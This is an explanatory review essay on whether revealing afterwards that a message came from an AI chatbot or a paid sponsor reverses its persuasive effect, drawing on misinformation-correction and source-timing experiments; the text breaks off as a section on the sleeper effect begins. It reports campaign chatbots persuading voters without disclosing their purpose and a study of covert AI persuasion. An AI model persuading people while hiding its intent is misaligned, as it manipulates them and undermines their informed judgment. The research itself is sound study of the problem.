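# Whether revealing an AI or paid source afterwards undoes persuasion

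## What it would mean to undo a belief change

Late disclosure means telling people about a message's source, sponsor or purpose after they have taken the message in. A newspaper does it when it adds a note that a company paid for an article people have already read. Psychologists do it when they debrief participants, telling them at the end of an experiment what was really going on. Researchers in psychology, marketing and political science have studied for decades whether late disclosure returns people's beliefs to where they would otherwise have been. This research now also applies to chatbots, which have begun to hold persuasive conversations with the public.

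Suppose a voter is undecided about a county plan for new bus lanes. She replies to a text message, chats for a few minutes with someone who seems to know the plan well, and ends up leaning in favour. The next day she learns that she was talking to a chatbot, which the campaign for the bus lanes ran and had instructed to persuade her. She may go back to being undecided, keep leaning in favour as much as before, or end up somewhere in between. It is also not obvious which of these she should do.

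Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms worked much like this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described AI agents that can hold thousands of text conversations a day and sometimes try to change voters' minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. One firm, Vector Political, counted 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in the first half of the year. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that they are using a virtual assistant. Where no such rule applies, a voter may find out late or never. A Cleveland woman who gets up to five political texts a day told NPR that she really has no idea who is on the other side.

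### What a disclosure can reveal and what it can change

The voter learned several things at once, and they bear on her belief in different ways. The news that her correspondent was an AI is an identity disclosure, which carries no information about anyone's purpose. The news that the campaign paid for the chat is a sponsorship disclosure. An intent disclosure would reveal that the chatbot's job was to persuade her, for whom, and under what instructions. She could learn all of this and still not know whether the lanes will shorten her commute. She would need a retraction for that, meaning a statement that an earlier claim was false or unsupported. People can easily mistake one of these for another, even though an AI can be impartial and a paid message can be true.

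A disclosure can also change what she believes about the bus lanes, what she does about them, or what she thinks of the campaign, and it can change one without changing the others. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which Green and Donahue told readers that a report was wrong, either because its author had made it up or because of a mix-up. Readers thought worse of the author who had lied, but the report's effect on their beliefs persisted equally in both cases. An experimenter who had asked only about the author would have concluded that the disclosure worked. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI-written content, where labels have tended to change people's evaluations more readily than what they select or share.

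Behaviour also has to be measured separately from attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to UK adults about real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes more did not reliably get more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The attitude effects came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the effects on behaviour came mainly from people who already had.

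That last finding complicates the idea of undoing persuasion. A chatbot may talk a supporter into signing a petition without changing any belief, so a later disclosure would have no belief to restore and the signature would stand. Late disclosure can affect behaviour only where an act has not yet happened or can be reversed. Hackenburg and colleagues included such an act at the end of their survey, when participants could redirect a donation to another charity. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organisation behind the petition. Researchers could measure how much of the behaviour a disclosure undoes by placing it just before a choice like that.

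### Measuring the share undone

For beliefs, three measurements give a simple index. Let B be the belief before the message, P the belief after it, and D the belief after the disclosure. The share undone is

U = (P − D) / (P − B)

Suppose the voter puts her support for the bus lanes at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, at 62 after the chat, and at 59 after she learns who ran it. The chat moved her 12 points and the disclosure reversed 3 of them, so U = 3/12 = 0.25. (Twelve points is realistic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured an average shift of 12.6 on such a scale from a chatbot instructed to hide its persuasive goal.) A value of 0 means the disclosure had no effect, and 1 means it fully reversed the change. U is negative if people believe the claim more strongly after the disclosure, and it exceeds 1 if they end up believing it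 less than they did at the start.

The index is unreliable when the message had little effect to begin with, because the denominator is then close to zero. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion during ordinary use of an AI assistant moved people about 0.05 points on a five-point scale over eight weeks, compared with 0.49 points for a single open conversation inside a survey. With a shift of 0.05 points, a random error of the same size in D could put U at 1 or at −1.

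For the same reason, computing U from group averages is safer than averaging it over individuals. If one person moves 2 points and returns all the way while another moves 20 and stays there, their U values are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, although the disclosure removed only 2 of the 22 points.

A bigger difficulty is that beliefs change without any disclosure. By the next day the voter has forgotten some of what the chatbot told her, and perhaps she would have slipped from 62 to 60 anyway. To find out, an experimenter needs a group that had the same chat and answered at the same time but learned nothing about the source. If that group is at 60, people who never had the chat are at 50, and the voter is at 59 after the disclosure, then the disclosure accounts for 1 point out of 10, and the share undone is 0.1 instead of 0.25. The experimenter needs the people who never had the chat because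 a news story about bus fares might meanwhile have lowered everyone's support for the plan, which would make last week's 50 the wrong baseline.

Experiments on retraction have long used both comparisons. In the standard task, as Desai and Reimers describe it, participants read about a warehouse fire. Some read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it and then read a correction, some read the claim with no correction, and some never see the claim. Corrected readers usually rely on the claim less than uncorrected readers but more than those who never saw it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Showing both parts of this result requires both comparison groups. Desai and Reimers' first experiment compared three kinds of correction with no correction, so it could show that corrections help, but it could not show how much influence remained because it had no readers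 who never saw the claim. In chatbot experiments, the control group also needs a conversation, since talking to an AI for seven minutes might itself affect people. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had their control group talk with an AI about a neutral topic.

Measuring the same people three times without such groups is cheaper, and the results can look clean. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado asked 200 Americans how likely it was that a fictional politician had taken a bribe, first before a prosecutor accused him, then after the accusation, and again after a second prosecutor denied it. Belief rose by seven to nine points and then returned to a level statistically indistinguishable from the start, so U was about 1. But the study had no participants who read the accusation without the denial, and it asked the same question three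 times in about 15 minutes.

Repeating the question can also distort the answers. Participants who have just learned that a chatbot was manipulating them can guess which answer would make them look sensible. Psychologists call cues to the expected answer demand characteristics. If our voter privately stands at 61 but reports 59 because that seems to be the expected answer, U comes out at 0.25 when the true value is 0.08.

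How much this matters in practice is unclear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson, who told participants the hypothesis outright, in a sample of more than 12,000, and found that the treatment effects did not change. This is reassuring about survey experiments in general, but less so about late disclosure, where the experimenter more or less tells participants that a trick produced their earlier answer and then asks for a new one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a gap between survey and everyday persuasion, but that does not settle the question either, because the covert assistant was subtler and people seldom had a persuasive conversation with it. Asking the second question in an apparently unrelated survey, or measuring an outcome that requires participants to give something up, offers better protection.

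### How much ought to be undone

Whether a U of 0.25 is a failure depends on what the disclosure gave people reason to think. Probability theory provides a benchmark for simple cases. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the lanes will shorten journeys. Someone then tells her that they will, and she judges that such a person is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, her odds should triple from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises her belief to 0.75.

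Suppose she then learns that the source would have made the claim whether or not it was true. Hearing the claim was then never evidence, so the factor drops from 3 to 1 and she should go back to 0.5. If she learns only that the source was an AI, and she has grounds to think this AI is as reliable as the human she had imagined, the factor is still 3 and she should stay at 0.75, so U should be zero. U should also be zero when people already knew what was disclosed, which is common with chatbots. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of participants in every group, including the group that saw no label, recognised that they had been talking to an AI.

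Most real disclosures fall in between, because they raise a suspicion without confirming it. Suppose an honest source makes the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, while a scripted source always makes it. If the disclosure leaves the voter thinking either kind of source is equally likely, she would expect to hear the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 65% of the time if it were false. The factor is the ratio of the two, about 1.46, and her belief should settle near 0.59.

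| What the voter learns | Factor | Belief that follows | Correct U |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source would have made the claim regardless | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| There is an even chance that the source followed a script | 1.46 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| The source is an AI as reliable as the presumed human | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The claim is certainly false | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The bottom row shows why retractions should be treated separately from disclosures about the source. Proof that a claim is false is new evidence against it and should move belief back well past its starting point, whereas a disclosure that only cancels the old evidence should return belief to that point.

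Retractions seldom come with proof, though, and are usually just one more person's word. Suppose the original claim tripled the voter's odds, and the denial comes from someone she trusts a little less, so it only halves them. She should end at odds of 3 to 2, or a probability of 0.6. Some of the original claim's influence survives even though she has made no mistake. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, built this point into a formal model of two contradictory reports. Their model also accounts for the fact that the reports are not independent, since whoever issues the retraction already knows about the first report. A newspaper that retracts a story under threat of a lawsuit, for example, might have done so whether or not the story was true.

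In an earlier conference paper by the same team, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019), 101 participants read short news reports and estimated how often reliable and unreliable sources would get such things wrong. From those estimates, the model predicted that belief in the retracted claim should stay above its starting level, while trust in the sources should fall. Participants did trust the sources less, and they showed the usual continued influence when they rated statements that built on the retracted claim. But when asked directly how probable the claim was, they went below the starting level, and so doubted it more than their own assumptions warranted. The same people would score under 1 on one measure and over 1 on the other. The starting level is somewhat uncertain, because the team inferred it from another group's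 answers instead of asking for it. In the 2020 paper, Desai and colleagues also report that very few individuals could carry out the full calculation, even though the group as a whole endorsed the assumptions behind it. So the model gives good reason to think that leftover belief can be reasonable, but it is weaker as an account of how individuals think.

There is also good evidence that people undo too little of a belief change when the right answer is beyond dispute. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) removed trust, politics and motive from the problem. Participants watched coloured balls come out of a box. One ball, the truth ball, was either blue or yellow, and participants had to judge which. The others were noise balls, half blue and half yellow. After several draws, the experimenters sometimes announced that a particular earlier draw had been a noise ball. The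 correct response is to believe what one would have believed without that draw, which is a U of 1.

Participants did not fully undo the change in their beliefs. Their beliefs moved about 50% less when old evidence was cancelled than after a new draw of the opposite colour, which should have had the same effect. They were also slower, less accurate and more erratic. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that cancelling old evidence is harder than adding new evidence because it requires working out what the old evidence had contributed. They accept that many earlier findings of continued influence could be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but their own findings cannot be.

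### Testimony and arguments the reader can check

All of this treats the message as testimony, something the voter believes because of who told her, but much persuasion works differently. If the chatbot had walked her through the arithmetic of bus timetables and she had followed each step, the arithmetic would be as sound after the disclosure as before. Likewise, if she had looked up a passage in the county's plan herself, finding out who pointed her to it would give her no reason to discount what it says. She ought to keep whatever part of her 12 points came from arguments like these.

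The sponsor chose what to show the reader, however, which is a reason to discount the evidence even when every item is accurate. In a hypothetical case with five studies of bus lanes, each study has a 60% chance of a favourable result if lanes shorten journeys and a 20% chance if they do not. A favourable result from one study picked at random therefore triples the odds that lanes work, raising an undecided reader's belief from 0.5 to 0.75. A campaign instead looks through all five studies and shows a favourable one if it finds any, which happens 99% of the time if lanes work and 67% of the time if they do not. The same genuine study, shown by the campaign, justifies a belief of only about 0.60. If the reader also knows that the campaign would have shown every favourable study it had, and it showed just one, she can infer that the other four were unfavourable. Her belief should then drop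 to about 0.16.

Conversations with AI systems have features of both testimony and argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbots that changed attitudes most were also the ones people said they learned most from (a correlation of 0.87 across conditions in their first experiment), and that prompting a model to supply information made it more persuasive. That looks like argument, whose influence should survive a disclosure. But participants in a seven-minute chat rarely verify anything, and an unchecked statistic is still testimony, even if it resembles evidence. Our voter could check the chatbot's figures the next day. If she does not, she is relying on a source she now has reason to doubt, and she should reverse part of her change in belief.

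No experiment can measure exactly how large that part is, because it depends on what each person took on trust. A practical substitute is to give another group the same disclosure before the message. In Bayesian reasoning the order in which facts arrive makes no difference, so if people who knew about the campaign from the start end at 56 and those who found out afterwards end at 59, the extra three points are hard to defend as a reasonable response to the evidence. The comparison is imperfect, since forewarned people may read less carefully or argue back more and so take different things from the same chat. Still, order does seem to matter. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, found that a source's credibility affected lasting belief only when readers knew of it beforehand. A disclosure that leaves in place the 6 points both groups keep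 has not failed, because the message moved people that far even when they knew about the campaign as they read it.

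## Experiments that retract a claim or name its source late

Much of what psychologists know about late corrections comes from invented news stories like the warehouse fire, which Johnson and Seifert used in 1994 and other researchers have reused since. The stories are artificial, but they let the experimenter control what readers learn and when. Some experiments retract a claim after readers have taken it in. Others reveal the source afterwards without retracting the claim, which is closer to the situation of a voter who learns that she was chatting with a campaign's bot.

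### The warehouse fire

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran the warehouse experiment online with the original text. Readers saw 15 short messages, one at a time, and could not go back. The opening messages reported the fire, and message 6 implied that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had helped cause it. At message 13, some readers learned that the warehouse had held no such materials, while a comparison group read that the injured firefighters had left hospital.

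Readers then answer questions in their own words. Some test memory, such as what business the firm was in. Others ask for an inference, such as why the fire spread so quickly, and two coders give a point to each answer that blames the paint or the cylinders. They gave a point to an answer about an exploding gas cylinder but not to one about envelopes and bales of paper that could easily catch fire. Among the 78 participants, those who had read the correction scored lower than those who had not, and all groups remembered the rest of the story about equally well.

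Connor Desai and Reimers, summarising earlier work, note that the continued influence effect appears even in readers who can recall the correction, and even in those warned beforehand that misinformation tends to persist.

Someone can score a point on this scale without quite believing the claim. A person who writes about gas cylinders may be using the only vivid detail in the story, and might say "probably not" if asked directly whether the cylinders existed. The news-report study by Madsen, Desai and Pilditch found the same kind of split between answers to direct and indirect questions. The warehouse task therefore measures how far a claim keeps shaping people's reasoning, which matters in its own right, but it can overstate how many of them still think the claim is true.

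An experiment by Greitemeyer comes closer to a real late disclosure. *Countering False Beliefs* (Chan, Jones and Albarracín, 2017) describes how Greitemeyer gave participants a research hypothesis and a paper that appeared to support it, then told them the paper had been retracted. They still believed the hypothesis more than a control group did. Apparently they had thought of their own reasons why it might be true, and those reasons seemed as good after the retraction as before. Similarly, if the chatbot got our voter thinking about how much time she loses behind parked cars, that thought could still shape her view of bus lanes after she learned its source.

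### How much influence remains

*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan, Jones, Hall Jamieson and Albarracín, pooled 52 sets of results from 6,878 people. It reports effects in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing experiments that used different scales. False claims moved people by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, depending on the method of averaging. Corrections moved them back by 1.14 to 1.33, and corrected people remained 0.75 to 1.06 away from people who had never seen the claim.

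These figures suggest that corrections undid roughly half of the change. Dividing what the corrections removed by what the claims had added gives a U of 0.47 at the lower end of the ranges and 0.43 at the upper end. The part removed and the part remaining should add up to the original shift, but they total only 1.89 to 2.39, probably because the comparisons came from different experiments. Dividing by that total instead raises U to between 0.56 and 0.60.

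*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019), a later meta-analysis, found much less remaining influence. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the correlation was 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was barely distinguishable from zero. If the claims in these studies had originally persuaded people as much as those in *Debunking* did, U would be above 0.95.

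It is unclear why the two estimates are so far apart. Averaging may be part of the reason, because corrected readers sometimes score below people who never saw the claim, and those results offset leftover influence in other results. Selective publication may also contribute. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, see signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish the ones that failed, and that researchers who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persisted. Both habits inflate the published effects but push U in opposite directions, so a middle value of U may be sounder than either of the numbers used to calculate it.

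A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 that was not statistically significant. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combined two different quantities. Chan and Albarracín had counted the effect of corrections as positive and the influence of misinformation that remained afterwards as negative, then averaged the two.

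Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, uses a diet to illustrate the problem. Someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five has five pounds of success and five pounds of failure, and nobody would average them and conclude that the diet did nothing. A pooled score of zero corresponds to a U, the share undone, of 0.5. When Simmons separated the effect of corrections from the leftover influence, the first was 0.48 and the second 0.39, which would make U about 0.55.

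Chan and Albarracín replied that they had never called corrections useless. By "debunking" they meant overturning a false belief, not merely weakening it, and they said only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities. They put the effect of corrections alone at 0.39. The critics are right about the arithmetic, and anyone who read the abstract as evidence that corrections do nothing drew the wrong conclusion. Butler and colleagues found that reading in 35% of 52 papers citing the study, while Chan and Albarracín found it in about 12% of the same papers. Simmons also advises against quoting any of these averages, including the separated ones, because the studies behind them differ so much.

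Individual experiments support that advice. In *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), the average opinion of 876 people rose from 4.08 to 4.82 after misleading information and fell only to 4.62 after a retraction. The retraction therefore undid about 27% of the shift (U = 0.27), compared with nearly all of it (U of about 1) in the bribery study by Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado. An average of one half is therefore a poor guide to what will happen with any particular claim. Still, the American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) concludes from the meta-analyses, as most researchers do, that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

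### Two accounts of why it remains

Psychologists have two main explanations for the continued influence effect. According to the model-updating account, people who read about an event build a mental model of what happened and why. In the warehouse story, the paint and the cylinders explain the explosions, the fumes and the speed of the fire. When message 13 retracts them, those details no longer have an explanation. Readers dislike that gap, and many keep a complete but wrong explanation rather than have none.

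According to the retrieval-failure account, the problem arises later, when someone asks readers about the fire. Readers have stored both the claim and its retraction, but the claim comes to mind easily, especially if they have met it several times, whereas remembering the retraction takes effort. On this view, readers may have fully accepted the correction but not think of it when they answer.

The two accounts have different implications for late disclosure. If the problem is retrieval, a reminder at the moment of decision should help a good deal, and it hardly matters when people first learned that a source was unreliable. If people have already built the claim into their understanding, information that arrives later may not dislodge it, even when they have that information in front of them.

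There is evidence for each account. Model updating is supported by the finding that retractions work better when they give another cause, such as arson in the warehouse. Giving another cause does not always help, though. In Connor Desai and Reimers' online experiment, the data were inconclusive about whether adding the arson explanation improved on a plain correction. *Debunking* found that claims persisted more among audiences who had come up with their own reasons for believing them, which fits the idea that explanations sustain belief. The main evidence for retrieval failure is that claims persist more when they are familiar and when people remember the retraction poorly.

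Neither account explains every result. In *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), participants in three experiments read 27 statements about a man called John. In the first experiment, one statement said he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and another said he and his wife had seen a marriage therapist. The affair explained the therapy, so withdrawing it should have left a gap in the explanation, and the bad impression should have lingered. Yet in two of the three experiments, readers who saw the damaging statement withdrawn ended up liking John as much as those who never read it. Perhaps people do not look for a connected explanation when they read a list of facts about a stranger, as they do when they read about a fire. Earlier work by the same team found that a retracted psychiatric diagnosis did continue to affect people's impressions, possibly because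 it fitted prejudices they already had.

### Naming the source after the message

All of these experiments withdrew the claim itself. Other persuasion experiments left the claim in place and named its source either before or after the message. O'Keefe pooled this second group in 1987 and found that credible and less credible sources differed less in persuasiveness when they were named after the message.

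Credible sources usually have the advantage when they argue for something the audience does not already believe, but less credible sources usually do better when the audience already agrees. Naming the source late weakened both advantages and helped whichever source would otherwise have done worse. In particular, a source with poor credibility that argued against the audience's views, as a campaign trying to win over opponents does, became more persuasive if people learned its name at the end.

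Timing effects averaged about 0.75 standard deviations in absolute size, which is large for persuasion research, though averaging absolute values tends to inflate the figure because chance differences in either direction count as positive. O'Keefe also concluded that people do more than attach a source's reputation to the position it has taken, because they could do that equally well before or after the message, and timing would then make no difference.

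Hey and colleagues studied this question with a retraction experiment. Their 435 participants, UK residents aged 18 to 32, read a news report about a waterworks that had stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. In the third paragraph, a man accuses a nearby pharmaceutical company of illegally dumping toxic waste. In the sixth, another man says that there is no evidence against the company and that its factory meets every standard.

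The design varied three things independently, making eight groups (2 × 2 × 2). The accuser was either a professional journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread something false or misleading. The man who denied the accusation was likewise a journalist or a blogger. The third variable was when readers learned about the two men. Early-disclosure readers saw a description of each man just before his statement. Late-disclosure readers were given only a common English name, such as Paul Wilson, and saw the description after reading the statement and answering questions about it.

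The questions were meant to reveal each reader's mental model. Nine of them, asked after the accusation and again after the denial, covered matters such as the health risk of drinking the water and the likely legal consequences. People who had never read the accusation could answer them too. Trained raters scored the written answers from strong disagreement with the accusation to strong agreement, without knowing which group each answer came from. Participants then spent 45 minutes on arithmetic, reasoning tasks and passages from *The Great Gatsby* before rating six statements that repeated or built on the accusation.

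The table gives the share of the variation between readers that each man's record explained, leaving aside the other factors in the design.

| Measure | Whose record | Described early | Described late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental model after the denial | Accuser | 9% | under 1% |
| Mental model after the denial | Denier | 6% | not yet known |
| Agreement with the accusation after 45 minutes | Accuser | 14% | under 1% |
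| Agreement with the accusation after 45 minutes | Denier | 12% | under 1% |

With early disclosure, readers believed the accusation more if the journalist made it, and gave it up more readily if he made the denial. With late disclosure, neither man's record made a detectable difference. For the final ratings, the data were five to six times as likely if the late descriptions had no effect as if they had one. Learning late that the denial came from an unreliable blogger did not restore belief in the accusation either.

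The late groups found out about the accuser before they read the denial, so those who had just learned that the accusation came from an unreliable blogger could have given the denial more weight, but they did not. By the end, early and late readers had received the same facts, only in a different order.

At the end of the experiment, however, everyone saw the descriptions again and rated how credible each man was. Readers rated the journalists far more credible than the bloggers, and the gap was no smaller in the late groups.

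Readers who knew only the accuser's name took the accusation into their mental models about as fully as readers who knew he was a reliable journalist, and Hey and colleagues point to earlier studies with the same pattern. People seem to give an unknown source the benefit of the doubt, so a source that hides a poor record has roughly as much influence as a good one. This helps explain why late disclosure has so much to undo. If voters treat an anonymous text message the same way, the sender gains by staying anonymous until the conversation is over.

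### What the water story can and cannot settle

Hey and colleagues interpret their result as strong support for model updating. Readers in the late groups had all the information about the sources well before the final test. Under a pure retrieval account, that information should have had at least some influence on their judgments, but none appeared. In the early groups, the accuser's record affected the final answers entirely through the mental models readers formed as they read.

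In the early groups, however, the mental model that readers had formed before the denial still predicted their final answers about as well as the revised model did. Revising a mental model therefore seems to leave the old version in memory, where people can still draw on it, which partly supports the retrieval account. The denier's record also had an effect that did not depend on the mental models, which the updating account does not explain.

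The experiment also did not establish that readers remembered which man had said what. Late-disclosure readers had to connect a description with a statement they had read nine questions earlier, on another screen. The credibility ratings do not test this, because participants had the descriptions in front of them and no reminder of who had made which statement. They may have known that the blogger was unreliable but never linked him to the accusation. Hey and colleagues think this unlikely but cannot exclude it, and they suggest repeating the claim when revealing its source. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) gives some reason to expect this would help. In its fictional news stories, retractions that reminded readers of the original claim reduced the claim's influence more than retractions that did not, and readers remembered them better.

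The questions may also have made late disclosure look less effective than it normally is. Participants wrote out their thoughts about causes and consequences before they learned who the accuser was. Given what *Debunking* found about people who generate their own reasons, this probably made them believe the accusation more firmly than ordinary reading would. People also do a good deal of this reasoning when they argue with a chatbot for several minutes, but not when they skim a sponsored post and see the label ten seconds later, so on this point the experiment may resemble conversational persuasion more than news.

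The late effects may not be exactly zero. Hey and colleagues estimated the standardised effect of the accuser's record at 0.35 with early disclosure and 0.03 with late disclosure. The margin of error around the late estimate extends up to 0.16, so the data rule out a late effect as strong as the early one, but not one almost half as strong. This is consistent with O'Keefe's finding that delay reduces the influence of credibility without necessarily eliminating it.

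The 45-minute delay also limits the result. Hey and colleagues included it so that immediate reactions to the sources would have time to fade (research on the sleeper effect studies how the influence of distrusted sources changes over time). For the accuser, they also took a measurement right after the denial and found no effect of late disclosure then either. They took no such early measurement for the denier, so the study could have missed an effect of late disclosure about him that lasted only a few minutes.

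Every group read both the accusation and the denial, so the experiment cannot measure what share of the accusation's influence disappeared. It shows only that this share did not depend on a source's record when readers learned of that record late.

Nobody who took part had drunk from the river in the story or heard of the company, so they had no opinion to defend. Corrections generally work better under such conditions. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found a correlation of 0.48 between receiving a correction and believing a false claim less when researchers had made the claim up, but only 0.14 when it came from the real world. The correlation was 0.15 for claims about politics and 0.18 for marketing. If late information about sources follows the same pattern, its effect on real political beliefs would be even smaller.

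There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Readers learned from the descriptions only that a man had been careless or misleading on an earlier occasion, which is weak evidence that he was wrong about the river, and they learned of no motive. Learning that the accuser worked for a rival drug company, or that someone had paid him to make the accusation, is a much stronger reason for doubt and might prompt readers to reconsider their conclusions. Advertising researchers have tested the timing of disclosures that reveal a commercial motive, but the water story disclosed no such motive. Its readers also had no way to act on what they believed, such as by voting or signing a petition.

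### Late information that does have an effect

Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2007) ran two experiments on people who were thinking carefully about a persuasive message. The source's credibility mainly affected how favourable participants' thoughts about the message were if they learned about the source first, and how confident they were in those thoughts if they learned about it afterwards.

Suppose our voter thinks during the chat that the lanes would get her to work faster. If she later learns that a campaign ran the chatbot, she will still have had that thought, but she might be less sure of it and so rely on it less when she decides what to support. By the same logic, if the chat had mostly provoked objections, the disclosure might make her less sure of those, and she could end up slightly more favourable to the lanes. The effect of late disclosure would then depend on whether people had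 found the message convincing or had argued with it.

This does not contradict Hey and colleagues, who measured how much readers agreed with the accusation but not how sure they were. A person can keep giving the same answer while becoming less sure of it. Lower confidence may matter later, when someone else offers a counterargument. Calculating the share of persuasion undone from people's stated positions could therefore miss an effect of late disclosure.

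An experiment on headlines challenges this more directly. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 people 36 headlines from social media, half true and half fabricated, and asked how accurate each one was. Some participants saw the label "true" or "false" just before each headline, some saw it alongside, and some saw it immediately after rating the headline. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels.

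Late labels reduced errors the most. Participants who had seen them misclassified 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group, compared with 8.6% fewer for labels shown alongside the headlines. Labels shown beforehand had little effect, with 6.6% more errors in one experiment and 5.7% fewer in the other. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a late label works like feedback on a test. People who have just committed to an answer pay attention to whether it was right, and remember the outcome better if it surprises them.

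The advantage of late labels over simultaneous ones came mostly from true headlines, which people believed more after late confirmation. For false headlines alone, late labels lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and simultaneous ones by 0.08, a difference that could easily be chance. Both lowered belief more than labels shown in advance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a label still works when it comes after a false headline, but weaker evidence that labels should come after. The drop in belief was also small, and because every participant had seen every headline, there is no way to tell how much of the headlines' original influence the labels removed.

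Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store the headline and the correction side by side and that the correction fades, which seems to go against Hey and colleagues. Brashier and colleagues argue that if false claims persist because people are unwilling to update, a warning in advance should work best, because readers who know from the start that a headline is false have nothing to update. Instead, it worked worst. They also raise another possible reason why advance labels did poorly. Someone who has just seen the word "false" may barely read the headline that follows, and so may not recognise it a week later as the one that carried the label.

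The two experiments probably measured different parts of the same process. A headline is a single claim that nothing else depends on, so the main difficulty a week later is remembering what the label said. An accusation in the middle of a story explains the events around it, so readers who discard it have to rework their understanding of the whole story. Persuasive conversations contain both isolated facts and chains of reasoning, and a late disclosure might undo the effect of the facts more easily than that of the reasoning.

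### News about the truth and news about the source

A simple explanation for the different results would be that people correct their beliefs when they later learn whether a claim is true, as in the study by Brashier and colleagues, but mostly do not when they later learn who made it, as in the study by Hey and colleagues.

The water story offers some support for this, because its readers received late information about both the truth and the two men's records. Agreement with the accusation fell on all nine questions after the denial, even though half the readers knew nothing about the man who made it. Late information about either man's record had no measurable effect. Comparisons between types of correction support the same conclusion. According to Walter and Murphy, corrections that explain the facts coherently outperform those that appeal to credibility. The American Psychological Association's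 statement cites evidence that corrections on social media work equally well whether they seem to come from an algorithm or another user, so people can apparently learn that a claim is false without caring much who tells them.

But these comparisons are uneven, because a statement that the company did nothing wrong contradicts the accusation, while a blogger's poor record only makes the accusation weaker evidence. As the bus-lane calculations showed, evidence against a claim should change belief more than losing evidence for it. We should therefore expect some of the difference between the effects of the two kinds of late news even if readers are sensible.

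A fair test has to hold the amount of information constant, as the coloured-ball experiment by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis did. Cancelling an old draw, which resembles discrediting a source, moved beliefs only about half as far as an equally informative new draw. This is the best evidence that people underuse late news about a source, even after allowing for the fact that such news is sometimes uninformative. It also suggests that they don't ignore it entirely. It is unclear whether the same proportion holds for persuasion, because the draws gave participants no arguments to think about.

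Delay could also account for part of the contrast. Brashier's labels appeared immediately after each headline, while Hey's late descriptions came after readers had worked through a set of questions. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when time passes between the claim and the correction, so a "false" label that arrived the next day might have done much worse. Participants in the headline experiment had rated each headline before they saw the late label, yet that label helped them most, so having already made up one's mind cannot be the whole obstacle. The water readers differed in that they had explained the event to themselves as well as judged it.

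The distinction between truth and source therefore holds up reasonably well as a difference in degree. These experiments don't show that late source information never works, because O'Keefe found a smaller effect rather than none, and no experiment revealed a source who had set out to deceive. Some disclosures also concern both truth and source. If the voter learned that the campaign had told its chatbot to quote a 20% saving in journey time whatever the studies said, she would learn that the figure was worthless as well as something about its source. She would then know which part of the conversation to disregard, which she would not know from hearing only that a campaign was behind it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections succeed more often when they come from the source of the false claim. The campaign has the least reason to withdraw the 20% figure, but this evidence suggests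 that a retraction would work best coming from the campaign.

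## Experiments that measure beliefs again weeks later

Our voter learns who ran the chatbot the day after her conversation, but the decision on the bus lanes may be two months away. If the news lowers her support at first, the drop could last until then, or it could fade while the chatbot's arguments continue to influence her. Psychologists have studied the second possibility, which they call the sleeper effect, since the 1940s. In the sleeper effect, information that gives people reason to give a message less weight, such as a distrusted source, at first limits the message's influence, which then rises over time. This kind of information is called a discounting cue, and a late disclosure is one that arrives after the message.

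### The army films and the first experiments

During the Second World War, the US Army showed its soldiers propaganda films from a series called *Why We Fight*. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield surveyed soldiers either five days or nine weeks after one of the films and compared them with soldiers who had not seen it. On some questions, viewers and non-viewers differed more after nine weeks than after five days, even though persuasion normally fades. Soldiers may have distrusted the army's motives at first, and later remembered what the film claimed but not who had made it. The researchers could not test this explanation because their study had only one source.

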